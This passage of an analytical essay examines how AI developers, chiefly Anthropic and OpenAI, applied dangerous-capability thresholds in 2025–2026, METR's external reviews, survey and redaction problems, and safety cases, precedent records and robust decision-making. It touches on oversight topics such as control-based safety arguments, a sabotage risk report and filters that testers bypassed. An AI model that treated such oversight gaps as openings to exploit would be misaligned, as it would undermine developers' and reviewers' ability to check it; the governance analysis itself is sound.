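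The evidence used to judge the threshold was also open to interpretation. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several ways the survey could have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at issue, and the most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". The lowest answer people could choose was a chance below 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and the survey would have looked unanimous.

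Five employees chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR (2026) found that one of them had never given a direct answer, and that Anthropic had counted this as a negative. Following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure, because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

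METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic may therefore have reached the right conclusion by a poor method. Careless survey design is at least as plausible an explanation for the poor method as motivated reasoning, and METR's review can't be used to determine which is correct.

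By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

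The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the figure was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. In its own assessment of progress up to October, METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Someone who wanted the figure to fall on a particular side of the threshold could therefore have found a plausible assumption that put it there. The figure also depends on the baseline, because an unusually slow period before October 2025 would make later progress look faster.

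In its 5 November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed this early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Anthropic may therefore have been wrong about the threshold but right about the risk.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case.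 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Karnofsky may be right that a company will admit an unwelcome fact once the penalty is gone. The admission may also have come because METR had just published its doubts, or because Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for its stock market listing, where misleading investors could have legal consequences. The public record doesn't show which mattered most.

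Zinner also points out that a day before that filing, Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected rate of progress. But a policy that allows both leaves some room to choose which to emphasise.

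### Other companies

There is less evidence about other companies, but OpenAI's record is also mixed. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, the precaution required extra safeguards but not a pause, so neither case shows what a company would do if the same doubt required a pause.

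OpenAI has also changed the list of dangers it tracks. In the 2024 tests of GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, persuasion was the only category it rated above low risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version of the framework, saying that other policies covered the problem, and persuasion does fit awkwardly in a framework about catastrophes. But removing a category means nobody has to decide whether the next model has crossed its threshold.

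In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which the group thought was enough to trigger the requirement. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's reading may have been what the drafters intended, but people outside the company learned of it only when the model came out.

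The number of such episodes known at each company is a poor basis for ranking them. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its policy and lets METR read private drafts, which makes its changes and mistakes easier to find. A company that discloses less could have bent its thresholds more often without outsiders noticing.

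## Can the two methods be combined in one procedure?

If people can manipulate either method to get the answer they want, a company might do better to use both, so that guessed probabilities have to be consistent with past cases and a favoured precedent has to be consistent with explicit calculations. But combining the methods might only give people more ways to manipulate the result. The outcome depends on how the procedure combines them and on who checks the result.

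### Safety cases

A safety case has one top claim, for instance that a planned release is safe enough. The developer keeps breaking this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

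*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to work out the idea for advanced AI. In its procedure, the developer lists the unacceptable outcomes, examines each part of the system alone, and then considers what the parts could do together. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system reliably behaves well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as models improve. (Anthropic already includes a review by Claude in its August Risk Report.) The developer may also attach a probability to each claim.

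Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sort the arguments differently, by whether a developer estimates the risk directly, compares the system with another one, or relies on guidelines. They adapted this list from European railway rules, which accept all three. The top claim of a safety case can also be either a limit on risk, such as a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event killing 1,000 people, or a comparison, such as that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver.

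In a hypothetical example, a company wants to give vetted customers a new model, B, for a year. Its top claim is that doing so has less than a 0.1% chance of leading to a cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage.

| Claim | Support | Chance that it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting will keep serious criminals out | It did so for Model A last year | 2% |
| Filters will stop any who get in | Testers got past the filters in a fifth of their attempts | 20% |
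| An attack that got this far would do less than $1 billion of damage | Specialists' judgement | 10% |

Each figure assumes that the defences above it have failed, so the company multiplies them and gets 0.04%. The 2% rests on a precedent, which a reviewer might distinguish by pointing out that Model B is much better at hacking, so criminals will try harder to get access. If the right figure is 10%, the total is 0.2% and the top claim is false. The break-even point is 5%, so the two models have to be similar enough to keep the figure below that.

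The developer writes the safety case, a separate team or an outsider reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. The system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't. This makes it harder to hide a doubtful comparison inside an overall judgement. But the person who wants the release still chooses the claims, and the result leaves out any danger that nobody listed. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case.

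### What AI developers left behind

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they design the system and maintain it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the others, and record who accepts the risk that remains. In much of the AI work, the developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found no serious enough problem. By comparison, an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the test results are only part of the argument. An AI company that followed the practice of these industries would have to explain what it did about pathogen research in the training data, as well as how well its filters work.

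The usual argument for AI safety cases is itself case-based. The argument is that they should work for AI because they worked in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues in effect distinguish that precedent, because success elsewhere is no reason for confidence if AI developers leave out the methods that produced it. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

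The 2024 proposals already address some of this. Buhl and colleagues describe a living document that the developer sketches during development, uses to choose safeguards, and updates after release, for example when someone finds a new way to bypass the filters. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it too brief. A defender could add that engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behaviour from its design, but nobody can do this for a frontier model, so developers have to rely on tests. This explains why developers use tests, but it does not show that the tests are any more accurate.

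Feakins and colleagues report a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. They warn that without this work, a safety case becomes "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

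They are less convincing on extreme harms. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it would rule out any release. They say the British standard eases this problem because it requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the company still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

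### A record that later decisions must follow

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it published a report on why they were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, noticed that it affected later decisions. When colleagues considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, somebody would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky likes this because it discourages changes that add risk but doesn't forbid any particular change.

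A judge who wants to depart from a precedent has to name a relevant difference between the two cases. A company could come closer to this practice by publishing an entry for every major release decision, with the facts, the reasons on each side, the deciding reason and an estimate of the risk. It would then have to follow its earlier entries or explain how the new case differs.

As in the reason model, if weak cyber filters outweighed the benefit to small firms in one entry, the company couldn't cite that benefit alone to release a later model with equally weak filters. It would need a new reason, such as having already used the later model to repair the most widely used software.

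The estimates let the company learn from the record as well as follow it. If 20 entries each give a 5% chance of serious misuse within six months, the company should expect about one such case. If the estimates are right and the cases are independent, there is less than a 2% chance of four or more. If four occurred, the company would have good reason to raise its next estimate. This only works for harms that happen often enough to compare with the estimates.

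The company still makes the decision, but it can no longer reword its reason for an earlier decision to suit a new model. If it has to justify departing from earlier decisions only when doing so adds risk, it can always become more cautious, so a bad early decision needn't bind it.

### What would make the record bind

The published reasons would have to be specific. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An entry that calls the safeguards "sufficient" could support almost any later release. Cotra would rather have outside investigators publish the evidence behind their conclusions than test a company's safety case. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge how well the investigators did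 their job.

A reviewer also needs access and the freedom to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review under older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto over publication. Five days before their review was published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its results. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

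Anthropic can still remove non-public information. For the November review of automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Such disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust the findings, but it would be less useful for a record of precedents, because if the company has redacted the reason for a decision, outsiders can't tell whether the next model is similar in the respect that mattered.

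A reviewer who has read the full text can partly make up for this. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. So reviews on broadly similar terms seem possible at other companies.

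Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

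By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Karnofsky sees a subtler difficulty in that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review it. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which shows that METR can be critical, but Gyges is right that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

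Finally, a company would have to face some consequence for departing from the record. At the moment, the main one would be embarrassment. California law might provide a stronger one, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to follow its earlier decisions or explain why a new case differs, an unexplained departure might break the law. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check for such departures. But companies have little reason to make this promise, and one that did could later amend its framework.

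### Many scenarios and no agreed probability

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. They look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them, work out the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it. For example, Lempert and David Groves found that a Californian water agency's plan was most vulnerable if the climate became drier, climate change cut imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground.

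The release table from earlier can be worked through by hand for 15 scenarios, which combine five chances of catastrophe (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%) with three severities (a tenth as bad as in the table, equally bad and ten times as bad). An option is tolerable in a scenario if its expected value is within 50 points of the best option's. Restricted release is tolerable in 13 scenarios, withholding in 9 and full release in 6. Restricted release fails only when the catastrophe is ten times as bad and at least 3% likely, so the company could release the model to vetted customers and plan to withdraw it if evidence suggested that those conditions held.

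Past cases can suggest which scenarios to include and how bad they might be, and the calculation shows how each option would fare in each scenario. But analysts have to choose the scenarios, and the board has to decide what is tolerable. If the analysts kept only the five scenarios with the worst catastrophe, withholding would be tolerable in all of them and restricted release in three. Counting scenarios also treats them as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does. The method is safer for finding where an option fails than for picking a winner by the count.

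### Choosing the method afterwards

A company with several methods can wait for the results and then use whichever one supports the release it wants. Suppose a model ought to be withheld, and three methods would each wrongly support release 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one will support release about 66% of the time, so a company that can choose among them is more than twice as likely to release the model wrongly as one committed to a single method. If release requires the support of all three, the chance of a wrong release falls below 3%, but the company will withhold more safe models.

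The company can reduce the problem by setting the order of steps in advance. Before testing a model, it could write down the closest earlier decisions and the scenarios it will consider. After the tests, it would estimate the risk. If the precedents and the estimate supported different decisions, the company would follow the more cautious one unless an outside reviewer agreed to an exception in writing.

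Medicine provides some evidence that this kind of commitment matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, such as the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

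Drug trials have an outside registry, but an AI company could change its own order of steps as easily as Anthropic amended its security footnote eight days before a release. The company could promise to apply changes only to models it hasn't started training, but someone would then have to decide whether a heavily retrained model counts as new.
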